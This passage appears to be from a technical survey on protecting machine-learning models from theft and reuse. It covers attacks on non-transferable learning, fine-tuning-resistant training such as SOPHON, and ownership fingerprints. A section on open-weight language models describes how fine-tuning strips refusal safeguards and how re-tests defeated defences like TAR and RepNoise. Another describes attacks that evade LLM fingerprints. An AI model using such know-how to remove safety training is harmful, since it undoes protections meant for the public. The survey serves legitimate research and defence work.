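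The abstract's claim that JailNTL is far better than attacks that change the weights holds for NTL models on STL10, where the gap is 34 points, but TransNTL did better in two of the six cases, both with CUTI-domain. JailNTL's advantage is more consistent on the source domain, where it lowered accuracy by less than five points in every case, while TransNTL lowered it by 5.8 to 18.1 points with so little data.

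The result for CIFAR-10 to STL10 also shows that NTL had removed little of the network's ability to recognise objects. With its weights unchanged, the network classified 61.4% of STL10 images correctly once they looked like CIFAR-10 images. The protection depended on the network detecting that an image came from a different dataset. Results were similar for three other network types, which scored between 49.2% and 68.2% on the same transfer.

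Returning less information would not help the owner much. When Xiang and colleagues left out step 4, so that f learned nothing from the protected model's answers, accuracy on STL10 fell only from 61.4% to 59.6% for NTL and from 64.7% to 64.0% for CUTI-domain. The answers helped more in the opposite direction, adding six to eight points. JailNTL did need the two-way training in step 3, without which it reached only 25.5% on the NTL model that blocked STL10.

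The need for source images is a real restriction, since the owner may keep the training data private. Xiang and colleagues argue that authorised users often have both the model and suitable data, and that either could leak. Very few images may be enough. With half as many images, accuracy on STL10 was still 54.6% for NTL and 63.0% for CUTI-domain. None of the training steps uses the source labels, so a thief would need only unlabelled images of the right kind.

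JailNTL's tables, like those in NTLBench, don't include an unprotected model, so they don't show whether disguising the images would also improve an ordinary copy's accuracy. On VisDA, where the source is computer renderings and the target is photographs, the attack recovered much less accuracy, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the larger difference between the domains. A thief whose images differ that much from the owner's would probably need to change the weights too.

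## Can a model be made too costly to fine-tune?

Researchers have slowed fine-tuning, but not reliably enough to make it impractical. In the best-known experiment, a protected image classifier's accuracy stayed near chance for 20 passes through the new data. When the same researchers switched training algorithms and ran 50 passes, the classifier outperformed a network trained from scratch.

That experiment comes from *SOPHON*, which Deng and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Their aim, which they call non-fine-tunable learning, is a model that stays accurate on its original task but takes at least as much effort to fine-tune on a restricted domain as training a new model from scratch. They count an attack as a partial success if the resulting model does better than one trained from scratch but worse than a fine-tuned unprotected copy. This standard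 doesn't include a comparison with fine-tuning a free pre-trained model, which the thief could do instead.

Deng and colleagues consider someone who downloads a public model and misuses it, for example to guess people's sexual orientation from their photographs. A thief with stolen weights is in the same technical position. The owner needs examples from the restricted domain in advance, as in target-specified NTL.

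### Training against a simulated thief

Write θ for the model's weights and φ(θ) for the weights after a thief has fine-tuned them with some strategy φ. L_A is the error on the restricted domain and L_S the error on the original one. The owner wants to minimise

−mean over φ of L_A(φ(θ)) + μ × L_S(θ)

where μ sets how much the original task counts. The difficulty is φ, which is a whole training run and has no formula. SOPHON therefore carries out short training runs and learns from them. ProDiF applies a similar two-level idea to a few filters, while SOPHON changes all the weights:

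1. The owner copies the current model and picks a fine-tuning strategy at random. The copy keeps its last layer or gets a new one, and the learning rate and batch size (the number of images per step) vary widely.
2. The owner fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on restricted images and measures its error on other restricted images after every step.
3. The owner adds up the 50 errors and changes the original model's weights to make the total worse.
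4. The owner takes one step of normal training on the original domain.
5. The owner repeats all this 800 times.

Adding up the errors along the way penalises a model that recovers early as well as one that recovers by the end. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would affect the end of a 50-step run requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. In step 3, SOPHON instead finds the change to the fine-tuned copy's weights that would harm it most, and applies that change to the starting weights. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may make the method less accurate.

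### Why simply raising the error is unstable

The usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right class. Training changes the score for that class in proportion to 1 − p, so the steps shrink as the model improves. If an owner trains the model to increase this loss instead, the steps grow as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues show five runs that failed this way, some with abrupt jumps and some with values the computer could no longer represent.

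Their first replacement, inverse cross-entropy, is −log(1 − p). The owner minimises it, and the push on the right class's score is p itself:

| Probability of the right class | Push when maximising the usual loss | Push with inverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The second replacement measures how far the model's output is from a uniform one, in which every class has the same probability. The gradient on each class's score is its probability minus 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so it is zero when the output is uniform. This loss needs no labels and blocks every way of classifying the restricted images, whereas inverse cross-entropy blocks only the task that the labels describe. With photographs of faces, for example, an owner could use inverse cross-entropy to block guesses about race and still allow guesses about gender.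 Deng and colleagues ran SOPHON more than 200 times with these two losses and saw no instability.

Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many small steps, need a different loss. They normally learn to predict the noise in an image. The "denial of service" loss is the average squared size of the prediction, so a model that minimises it predicts no noise and therefore removes none.

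Inverse cross-entropy may hide knowledge instead of removing it. In tests with low learning rates, copies protected by SOPHON scored between 0.9% and 1.4% on CIFAR-10, below the 10% expected from guessing. As with the *Authority Backdoor* lock, a score below chance suggests the network can still identify the right class.

### SOPHON's own results

Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer on ten ImageNet classes and protected it against fine-tuning on one restricted dataset at a time. When that dataset was CIFAR-10, 20 passes of fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on it only from 10.0% to 14.3%. Protection lowered accuracy on the original domain from 99.6% to 96.2%. The last column below is the gap between the unprotected copy and the from-scratch network.

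| Restricted data | Trained from scratch | Unprotected copy, fine-tuned | SOPHON copy, fine-tuned | Most a defence can take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% | 22.2 points |
| CINIC (similar photographs) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 23.1 points |
| STL10 | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 25.4 points |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 0.6 points |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 8.4 points |

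On MNIST, SOPHON lowered the stolen copy's accuracy by 87 points, but the thief could lose at most 0.6 points, because they had enough labels to train a model from scratch that was nearly as accurate as an unprotected copy. In another test, the thief had nothing to gain from stealing the model, since a ResNet-18 reached 72.1% on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch and an unprotected stolen one reached 71.5% after fine-tuning.

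The SVHN score stayed at exactly 19.6% from the first pass to the last in all five repeats, which is the share of 1s in the SVHN test set. The MNIST score stayed at 11.3%, the share of 1s there, for at least 15 passes. These networks were giving the same answer to every image, so the fine-tuning had not started to work. This is different from learning slowly or having no useful features left, and a thief can look for a way to get the fine-tuning working.

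SOPHON also worked on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 and protected against fine-tuning on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. After 20 passes through CelebA, the protected model's error in predicting noise was 0.705, worse than the 0.614 that a new model reached after one pass. However, the protected model's error had fallen from 0.750 at the fifteenth pass and was still falling when the test ended. Protection slightly raised the error on CIFAR-100, from 0.478 to 0.500.

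### What happened when the attack ran longer

Deng and colleagues got their main results with momentum, a basic training algorithm that applies one learning rate to all the weights. They also tried three algorithms that adjust the rate for each weight separately. Accuracy was still rising when those runs ended, so they continued them for another 30 passes through the training data.

| Training algorithm | From scratch, 20 passes | Unprotected copy, 20 passes | SOPHON copy, 20 passes | SOPHON copy, 50 passes |
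|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | not given |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adadelta, the thief's model finished 14 points above one trained from scratch and 8.5 below an unprotected copy, so SOPHON removed a little over a third of the advantage of stealing the model. With Adam, it removed about half. The Adagrad results had a standard deviation of 32 points, which suggests that some runs recovered almost fully and others hardly at all. A thief could repeat the run and keep the best result.

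Deng and colleagues reply that the thief spends ten times the effort, because fine-tuning takes 40 to 50 passes through the data and training from scratch takes only 3 or 4. The extra training is a real burden, though a modest one for a network and dataset of this size, and it produces a better model than training from scratch ever did. SOPHON therefore met its goal for training time but not for accuracy.

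The simulated thief is the likely reason. It also used Adam, but it stopped after 50 steps. By the paper's count of 250 steps per pass, the Adam runs stayed at chance for about 2,500 steps before they began to recover. SOPHON had trained the model to resist the beginning of an attack, and the resistance lasted far longer than the simulation but not indefinitely. (The step count fits a thief with all 50,000 training images better than the half that the paper describes.)

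### The NTLBench re-test

Hong and colleagues included SOPHON in NTLBench and got very different results. Full fine-tuning on labelled images raised the protected model's accuracy to 72.9%, the highest that any of their attacks reached on any of the five methods, even though SOPHON was the one designed to withstand that kind of attack. SOPHON also made the model worse for its owner, lowering accuracy on the original domain to 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training.

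| | SOPHON's own test | NTLBench re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Network | CAFormer, 53.9 million weights | VGG-13 without batch normalisation |
| Original domain | Ten ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 or STL10 |
| Restricted domain | CIFAR-10, with different classes | The other of the two, with the same classes |
| Original accuracy, ordinary and protected | 99.6% and 96.2% | 88.2% and 69.5% |
| Restricted accuracy before the attack | 10.0% | 24.8% |
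| Thief's share of the training data | Half | One tenth |
| Length of the attack | 20 passes | Up to 50 passes |
| Restricted accuracy after the attack | 14.3% | 72.9% |

The gap probably comes from the protected model, since a stronger attack doesn't explain it. The thief in NTLBench had far fewer images, and 50 passes through them is less training than 20 passes through half of CIFAR-10.

The two domains in NTLBench share their classes. The features used to recognise a cat in CIFAR-10 are mostly those used in STL10, so SOPHON had to preserve and destroy largely the same ones. SOPHON's own test was easier, since a network can tell a church from a petrol pump without features suited to frogs and deer. The choice of network may also matter. Deng and colleagues found that larger networks generally kept more of their original accuracy, and that a VGG network, the smallest of the five they tried,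 did worst at both keeping that accuracy and resisting fine-tuning.

There are also signs that the protection was never fully in place. The NTLBench model still scored 24.8% on the restricted domain before any attack. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it on a tenth of the original data, its original accuracy rose from 69.5% to 83.4%, so the model they attacked was still some way from finished. They say SOPHON needs an extremely high number of training epochs, and NTLBench allowed 50. The re-test is therefore better evidence that SOPHON is hard to apply than that it fails under fine-tuning once applied. Deng and colleagues' own 50-pass runs are the evidence for that failure.

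The two papers also disagree about non-transferable learning (NTL). Deng and colleagues fine-tuned an NTL-protected CAFormer to 84.4%, about the same as an unprotected copy. In NTLBench, the best labelled attack on NTL reached only 37.8%. A thief deciding which of the two defences to attack would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two studies. CAFormer is easier to train than NTLBench's VGG-13, which strengthens the suspicion that some of the attacks in NTLBench failed because the model didn't train properly.

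### Pruning weights that the new task needs

SOPHON leaves the network with its full capacity. *Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024) reduces that capacity by setting most of the weights to zero. Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller, but here the owner removes weights that the restricted task needs and the original task can spare.

The loss has three parts. Two are familiar from NTL: the error on the original domain, and a capped reward for errors on the restricted domain. Because a high error can still leave the classes neatly grouped in the features, Ding and colleagues add a third term that targets the groups themselves:

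R = γ × (distances between class averages) / (distances of images from their own class average)

The numerator adds up the distances from each class's average feature list to the average of all of them. The denominator adds up the distances from each image's features to its own class's average. γ sets the strength. A small R means the classes overlap. Suppose each image has one feature, and class A has images at 0 and 2 while class B has images at 10 and 12. The ratio is 10/4, or 2.5. If A's images move to 0 and 10 and B's to 1 and 11, the ratio falls to 1/20, or 0.05.

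In that second case, though, no A image has the same features as a B image, so a further layer could still separate them. Ding and colleagues prove that at least one feature extractor both minimises the ratio and makes two classes indistinguishable, but not that every extractor with a small ratio makes them indistinguishable.

The pruning alternates between two versions of the weights. The owner trains the first version on the loss while keeping it close to the second, then shrinks the second towards zero so that its small weights become zero. The owner also keeps a running record of the difference between the two versions and uses it to pull them together. The process stops when it converges or when 99% of the weights are zero.

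To measure the result, Ding and colleagues fine-tune the protected model on samples of different sizes, train a new network on the same samples, and plot both accuracies against the number of images on a logarithmic scale. Their score is the area between the curves, which is positive if the stolen model helps and negative if the thief would do better training from scratch. The score doesn't depend on a single choice of dataset size.

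The simulated thief fine-tuned every layer for 30 passes with Adam. Over 20 transfers between digit datasets with a VGG-11, the scores average −0.40 for pruning (the paper's abstract gives −0.54), 1.04 for NTL and 1.27 for CUTI-domain. Pruning scored below zero in 16 of the 20 transfers. The clearest exceptions were the two between SVHN and SYN-D, a set of computer-generated digits, which scored about 0.5 in both directions. The defence was therefore weakest between datasets that look alike, where a thief has most to gain.

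A very negative score does not mean extra protection. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned MNIST model on 10% of USPS, its accuracy was between 21% and 32%, depending on the learning rate. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the same type of network reached 83% from random weights with about half as many images. The pruned copy, like SOPHON's, was a bad starting point for training, and a thief who has the weights can replace the zeroed ones with new random values. The reported attacks varied the learning rate and the number of trained layers but did not try this replacement.

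The evidence is weaker for larger photographs. Ding and colleagues pruned 80% of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, the same ten ImageNet classes, to restrict its transfer to ImageWoof, which contains ten dog breeds. Accuracy on the original classes fell from 83.3% to 81.7%, and the restricted score was 43.7%. When the two datasets were swapped, accuracy on the original classes fell by 6 points and the restricted score was still 68.7%. Neither result includes a score for a model trained from scratch. Pruning was also less effective on encoders trained without labels, whose features still formed visible groups by class, and Ding and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to its settings.

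### Choosing an architecture that transfers badly

*ArchLock* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2024) moves the defence from the weights to the arrangement of the layers. The owner searches for an architecture that learns the original task well and the restricted one badly. Training every candidate on both tasks would take too long, so *ArchLock* uses "zero-cost proxies", quick measurements of an untrained network that estimate how well it would do once trained. An evolutionary search keeps the promising designs and varies them.

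Hong and colleagues describe the search as looking for the architecture that performs worst on the restricted task even with the best possible weights for that task. This assumes a stronger thief than SOPHON does, one who finds those weights however long it takes. Changing the training algorithm can't overcome this limit.

*ArchLock* reports that its method reduced transferability by up to 30% on one standard collection of architectures, NAS-Bench-201, and up to 50% on another, TransNAS-Bench-101, with a loss of less than 2% on the original task. These are the largest reductions, so a thief would lose less in an average case. The owner must choose the architecture before training, so the method can't protect a model that has already been trained.

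The thief doesn't have to keep the stolen model's architecture. Yosinski and colleagues showed that the early layers of a network work well under new upper layers, so a thief could move them into a better architecture. In the from-scratch baseline, the thief can pick any architecture.

### Encoders that resist a new head

Companies that sell embeddings don't give customers the weights, so they only need to stop customers from training a new head for a restricted task. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed EncoderLock for this situation in *Probe-Me-Not*. The attacker has about 10% of the restricted dataset and may train any head, with any settings, but can't change the encoder. The paper explicitly excludes model theft.

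EncoderLock works in rounds:

1. The owner calculates how strongly each weight affects the error on the restricted domain, divides by its effect on the original domain, and selects the weights with the highest ratios.
2. The owner changes only the selected weights, to minimise L_S + log(1 + α × L_S / L_A).
3. The owner trains a new head from random weights on restricted data. If it still does well, another round begins with more weights.

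The logarithm in step 2 keeps the penalty from outweighing the original error when that error is already close to zero. Step 3 serves the same purpose as SOPHON's simulated thief but requires much less computation, because only the head needs training. The whole procedure took 0.1 to 6 hours on one graphics processor.

Over 20 transfers between digit datasets with a VGG-11, the average accuracy of a new head fell from 81.4% to 20.4%, while accuracy on the original digits fell from 97.1% to 95.3%. For MNIST, the owner changed about 0.06% of the weights. The defence was weakest for encoders trained on SYN-D, where a new head still reached about 41% on SVHN and on MNIST-M.

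An owner without labels can use a second version, which makes the model's features for different restricted images hard to tell apart. A third version needs no images, but the owner must still know their theme, such as "military vehicles". A language model writes descriptions that fit the theme, an image generator turns them into pictures, and the owner trains the model against those pictures.

These numbers offer little assurance against a thief who holds the weights, because the thief can fine-tune the whole encoder and EncoderLock changes very few of its weights. NNSplitter altered even fewer, and ordinary fine-tuning on new digits removed nearly all of its effect. EncoderLock's changes are more carefully chosen, so their effect might last longer, but this needs testing.

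### More steps, or more expensive steps

The compute needed to fine-tune a model is the number of training steps multiplied by the compute per step. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), by Zheng, Bai, Bullins and Yeh, explains mathematically how a model can need many training steps to adapt.

Picture the error as a valley over the space of possible weights. If the valley is a round bowl, training heads straight for the bottom. If it is a long, narrow trench, a step large enough to make progress along the floor would overshoot the steep sides, so the steps must stay small. The condition number κ measures this. It is the curvature in the steepest direction divided by the curvature in the shallowest. With the step size set by the steepest direction, plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance along the shallowest by

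1 − 1/κ

at each step. Cutting that distance to 1% takes about 44 steps when κ is 10, and about 46,000 when κ is 10,000.

If a thief trains only a linear head with a squared-error loss, the curvature of the loss depends only on the features. Let X be the matrix of input data, with one row per example, and let θ be a linear feature extractor. The curvature matrix is then θᵀXᵀXθ, up to a constant factor. The owner trains θ so that this matrix has a high condition number on the restricted data and a low one on the original data. This is possible only if the two datasets vary in different directions. If XᵀX were the same for both, the condition number would be too, and the owner would face the same difficulty as the thief. NTLBench's closely related domains pose a milder form of this problem.

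A high condition number slows one method of training without removing information from the features. A thief can rescale the features so that they vary equally in all directions, which brings κ back to 1. For a linear head with squared error, the thief can also solve for the best weights directly. Rounding errors and noise limit both methods when the features vary very little in some directions. Algorithms such as Adam do part of the rescaling automatically, and these were the ones that broke SOPHON. Poor conditioning would explain that pattern, though Deng and colleagues did not measure it. The theory is exact for linear models but gives no guarantee for deep networks, where experiments test whether the idea carries over.

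*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) instead makes each fine-tuning step take more memory and time. The method replaces a model's MLP layers (the fully connected blocks that hold much of a language model's weights) with long chains of thin layers, then trains the chains to imitate the originals. A computer running the model can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but training requires keeping those outputs for the backward pass (backpropagation), so the extra depth raises the memory needed for training. It also lengthens the backward pass more than the forward one, and the unusual structure tends to destabilise fine-tuning.

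The claim is moderate, a "measurable locking effect" against attackers who know about the defence. The locked model also runs more slowly for customers than the original, even with specially written code. One obvious response for a thief is to recompute the discarded outputs when they are needed for training, which saves memory but takes longer. Another is to reverse the owner's procedure by training ordinary layers to imitate the chains. The lock's value depends on how much work that reversal takes compared with fine-tuning a free model.

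### Language models with open weights

Most research on resistance to fine-tuning now concerns language models and is meant to prevent harm. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests or to lack certain hazardous knowledge, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can undo that. The developer faces the same technical problem as the owner of a stolen model, because someone with all the weights is training them on a domain where the developer wants the model to keep performing poorly.

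The developer at least knows roughly what to block. But if an equally capable model without the safeguard is free to download, even a perfect defence won't stop attackers from getting the same capabilities.

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, which, like SOPHON, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and updates the model to withstand them. They reported that its safeguards survived most of the attacks they tested, including some with thousands of training steps. Rosati and colleagues proposed RepNoise, which is meant to turn the model's internal representations of harmful text into noise, so that little is left to recover.

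Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes to the original tests, some as slight as a different random seed or order of training examples, defeated the defences in many cases. The researchers argued that a defence's developers can easily mistake one failed attack for proof that a safeguard is durable. SOPHON's results fit that warning, with 10.6% under one standard algorithm and 78.8% under another.

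The most durable result published up to 2025 came from filtering the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training their models. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood. They could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

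Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data comes close to the standard Deng and colleagues set. A model that never learned a subject gives an attacker little head start, so teaching it that subject takes nearly as much effort as it would have originally. Filtering works here because hazardous biology is a small, separable part of what a language model learns. An owner who wants to prevent commercial reuse can't filter in the same way, because the general features a thief would build on are the ones that make the model useful to its customers.

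## Can the owner prove that an adapted model came from theirs?

An owner can often show that an adapted model came from theirs if the thief kept training the copied weights and the owner can examine the adapted model directly. This is much harder when the owner can only send inputs to the suspect model and read its answers. A thief who trains a new network on the stolen model's outputs may leave almost no evidence.

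An ownership test can miss a copy or wrongly flag a model that someone trained themselves. Researchers often combine both errors in one score, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen copy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unrelated model. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even with a high AUC, the owner still has to decide how suspicious a model must look before they accuse anyone.

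### What a new set of labels removes

A typical watermark is a backdoor that makes the model give any image containing a secret pattern a chosen label, such as "cat". The usual fingerprint needs no special training. The owner makes adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them) and checks whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes. An ordinary copy usually does, because its decision boundaries (the places where its answer changes from one class to another) are nearly the same as the original's.

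Both tests check for a particular output. If the thief replaces the classifier head to recognise letters, the model no longer has an output for "cat", and the new head's boundaries separate letters. The features may still react to the secret pattern, but the owner needs another way to detect this. Retraining the whole network can weaken the reaction itself. *DeepTaster* (Park, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Lukas and colleagues in which transfer learning removed nearly all of the 11 watermarks tested.

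Non-transferable learning (NTL) has the same weakness when the owner uses the model's failure on patched images as a watermark. Wang and colleagues argue that this watermark should outlast an ordinary backdoor, which a network learns separately from its main task and can lose during retraining. But the removal attacks they tried, and the later TransNTL attack, all kept the owner's classes. If a thief changes the classes, the owner can't use wrong answers on patched images as evidence, because the copy's outputs no longer include the correct classes.

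Some watermarks are designed for transfer learning. In *Subnetwork-Lossless Robust Watermarking for Hostile Theft Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning Models*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2022) generate secret test images that belong to neither the source nor the target domain. They train the network to give chosen answers to those images, changing only a small group of weights that matter little to its main task (less than 0.05% of the weights in one network). All the secret images still produced the chosen answers after four transfers, two between rotated digits and two between styles of picture such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.

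The classes stayed the same in all four transfers, so the answers chosen for the secret images were still available. Jia and colleagues also used the relationship between source and target images to generate the secret images, and an owner can't do that for a target the thief picks later. Their main score counts how many secret images still get the chosen answers after transfer. It doesn't measure how often an unrelated model would give the same answers, which an owner would need to know before accusing anyone.

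### Comparing answers across images

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, avoid the missing labels by comparing a model's outputs with each other. If two images get similar outputs from the owner's model, they should also get similar outputs from an adapted copy, whatever the classes now are. The method, sample correlation (SAC), measures the similarity of images i and j as the cosine of the angle between their lists of output probabilities, oᵢ and oⱼ:

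Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖)

With n images, each model produces an n-by-n grid of similarities. The distance between two models is the average difference between their grids:

distance = Σᵢⱼ |Cᵢⱼ(suspect) − Cᵢⱼ(owner)| / n²

In this invented example, the owner's model has two classes and the adapted copy has three different ones.

| Image | Owner's model | Adapted copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
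| B | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| C | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |

The similarity of A and B is 0.99 in the owner's model and 0.98 in the copy. The corresponding figures are 0.22 and 0.33 for A and C, and 0.35 and 0.38 for B and C. The distance is about 0.03, even though the two models have no output in common.

The choice of images matters because any two competent models treat easy images alike. One version of SAC uses images that both the owner's model and the owner's trained imitations of it get wrong. The other makes confusing images by pasting patches of one image into another, a step that took 4.45 seconds on CIFAR-10.

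Guan and colleagues adapted a stolen CIFAR-10 classifier to ten classes from CIFAR-100. They ran the test with the suspect model's full output probabilities, and then with only its top prediction.

| Model for the new classes | Accuracy | AUC, full probabilities | AUC, top answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 72.4% | | |
| Stolen, whole network retrained | 77.9% | 1.00 | 0.0 |
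| Stolen, last layer retrained | 34.0% | 1.00 | 0.9 |

SAC also scored 1.00 when a model trained on 100 classes of Tiny-ImageNet was transferred to another 100. Guan and colleagues could not apply three rival methods (IPGuard, CAE and EWE) to either change of classes. All three had scored 1.00 when the CIFAR-10 model was transferred to distorted versions of the same ten classes, so the new labels made the methods unusable.

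With only the top answer from each model, SAC had an AUC of 0.0 on the retrained copies, which are the ones a thief would want. That is worse than guessing, and it means the retrained copies looked less like the owner's model than unrelated models did. SAC still worked on the copy with a new last layer, but that copy was only 34% accurate, far worse than a model the thief could have trained independently.

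The perfect scores also come from few models. Guan and colleagues trained five of each kind, and in the transfer tests the stolen and unrelated models all had the same type of architecture. Even if none of five unrelated models is wrongly flagged as stolen, the test's true false-positive rate could still be up to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Guan and colleagues also leave the best choice of threshold to future work.

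### Finding out which feature extractor a model uses

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, need only the top answer. They call the original model the teacher and the adapted one the student. For an ordinary image x, they search for a second image x′ that gives the teacher's feature extractor Φ almost the same features:

minimise ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ over all valid images x′

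The second image can look like meaningless noise. A student built on that teacher extracts nearly the same features from both images, so its new head should put them in the same class. There is no particular reason to expect this from a student with a different feature extractor. The owner sends many such pairs to the suspect model and counts how many are put in the same class.

Chen and colleagues built 126 students from seven public teachers, using six datasets and three head designs. With 100 pairs for each teacher, they identified the right teacher every time. They also tested models that came from none of the seven, for which the method should have named no teacher. It wrongly named one for 5 of 18 students built on an eighth model and 5 of 36 networks trained from scratch. The combined false positive rate is about 19%, which is far too high to support an accusation.

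Many of the chance matches happen because a student puts most strange images in one class, so two unrelated noise patterns get the same answer. One digit-recognition student matched on 86% of the pairs made for the wrong teacher. Chen and colleagues' stricter version ignores the most common matching answer and requires at least seven other matches. It made no mistakes on the 126 students whenever it reached a verdict, but those students all had a teacher on the list, so the result doesn't show whether it would clear models that came from none of the listed teachers.

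The 126 students also had frozen features, which is the easiest case. Identification accuracy generally fell as more of the network was fine-tuned, especially in networks with batch normalisation. A thief can also deliberately make identification harder. Cropping each incoming image slightly and resizing it cut the number of students identified from 21 of 21 to 13, and lowered the student's accuracy by about five points. Retraining the student to move its features away from the teacher's cut the number identified to 7 of 21, and raised the students' average accuracy from 77.5% to 79.1%.

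### Testing for the owner's data

A copy may also keep traces of the owner's training data. Park and colleagues look for these in adversarial examples, by calculating the small change to an image that most disrupts the suspect model's output. They then convert that change into its frequencies, which separate fine patterns from coarse ones. They train a detector on these frequency patterns from the owner's models and run it on 288 from the suspect. If the detector matches more than half to the owner's models, they classify the suspect as stolen.

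Park and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-10 network to MNIST digits and repeated each test ten times. The detector identified 60% of the copies after two passes through the new data, and 90% to 100% after four to eight. DeepJudge, an earlier method, identified none. The detector's margin was narrow, because it recognised on average only 54% to 70% of the patterns from the adapted copies. On networks trained only on MNIST, it recognised fewer than 10% on average and wrongly flagged none of the 30.

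The detector depends on prior exposure to the suspect model's architecture, and it missed every CIFAR-10 model that used either of two architectures new to it. A thief can also make detection less likely by training on a few adversarial examples. The detection rate fell to 60% when these examples made up 5% of the training data. The method identifies a dataset rather than a particular model, so it would also flag anyone who lawfully trained a network on CIFAR-10. The test therefore makes sense only for an owner whose data nobody else could have.

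Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, use private data more directly to test diffusion models. The owner sets aside a secret list of training images, called the evidence set. A diffusion model usually reconstructs images it trained on slightly better than new ones, and the test, MiO, looks for that advantage across the whole list:

1. The examiner adds noise to an evidence image, has the suspect model predict the noise, and measures how well the prediction recovers the original. The examiner does this at 50 noise levels.
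2. The examiner compares the result with a threshold for that image, set so that an image the model had never seen would pass about once in 1,000 times.
3. The examiner counts the passes and calculates how likely such a count would be by chance. A probability below one in a million counts as proof that the suspect memorised the list.
4. A separate check confirms that the owner's own model reconstructs the list much better than public models do.

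On CIFAR-10, 75.3% of the owner's training images passed at this setting, and the AUC for telling training images from new ones was 0.982. The AUC stayed at 0.976 or above after two kinds of fine-tuning and two levels of random noise added to the weights. But the fine-tuning was short and used familiar images, so these figures are little evidence about a copy trained at length on a new domain. For Stable Diffusion, Jiang and colleagues also tried adapters trained for 2,000 steps on other photographs or synthetic images.

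The test failed on a distilled copy. Jiang and colleagues generated 50,000 images with the stolen model and trained a new one on them from scratch. The AUC fell to 0.492, no evidence images passed at the reported precision, and the test rejected the owner's claim. The new model had not been trained on the secret images and shared no weights with the stolen one. Their threat model excludes independent retraining, but a thief could still do it. *IPRemover*, by Zong, Chow and colleagues, reports a similar attack on classifiers. The attack used only training images generated from the stolen model and defeated six watermark and fingerprint tests.

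The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on step 2. With 5,000 evidence images, an unrelated model should pass about five (0.1%) by chance, and by the test's arithmetic it takes 20 passes to count as proof. If the true rate were 0.4%, about half of unrelated models would reach 20. The check in step 4 would not protect them from being wrongly flagged, because it is not run on the suspect model.

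### Lineage tests for language models

A thief who fine-tunes a language model usually keeps its vocabulary, so the model still has the outputs that a watermark needs. The owner can train the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a suspect model. But a thief who hosts the model can filter prompts and replies as well as retrain it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues designed attacks that bypassed all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they tested while keeping the models useful.

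An owner who can obtain the suspect's weights has better options. Zeng, Wang and colleagues found in *HuRef* (2023) that once pre-training has settled, the overall direction of a language model's weights hardly changes during later training. Models trained separately point in unrelated directions. A thief could disguise a copy by reordering or rotating its internal dimensions, which changes the stored numbers but not the answers. HuRef therefore compares products of matrices in which such changes cancel out. One of them is

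M = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

where X holds the internal codes for a selection of words, and W_Q and W_K are two of the weight matrices in an attention layer. If the thief multiplies W_Q by some matrix R and W_K by the matching inverse, W_Q W_Kᵀ is the same as before. HuRef turns the result into a picture of a dog, so that an owner can publish a recognisable fingerprint without publishing the weights.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares internal representations instead. The examiner feeds the same texts to both models and records the features at a chosen layer. If X and Y hold those features, with one row per text and the average subtracted from each column, the similarity is

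CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Like SAC, this measures whether two models agree about which inputs are alike. Reordering or rotating the features doesn't affect it, and the two models can have different numbers of features, so it also works on a copy that someone has pruned to a smaller size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that it survived fine-tuning, pruning and merging, in which someone combines the weights of several models. One case was Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through about 700 billion tokens of further training. Good models trained separately also learn to group texts in partly similar ways, so a high score means little until the examiner knows how unrelated models score.

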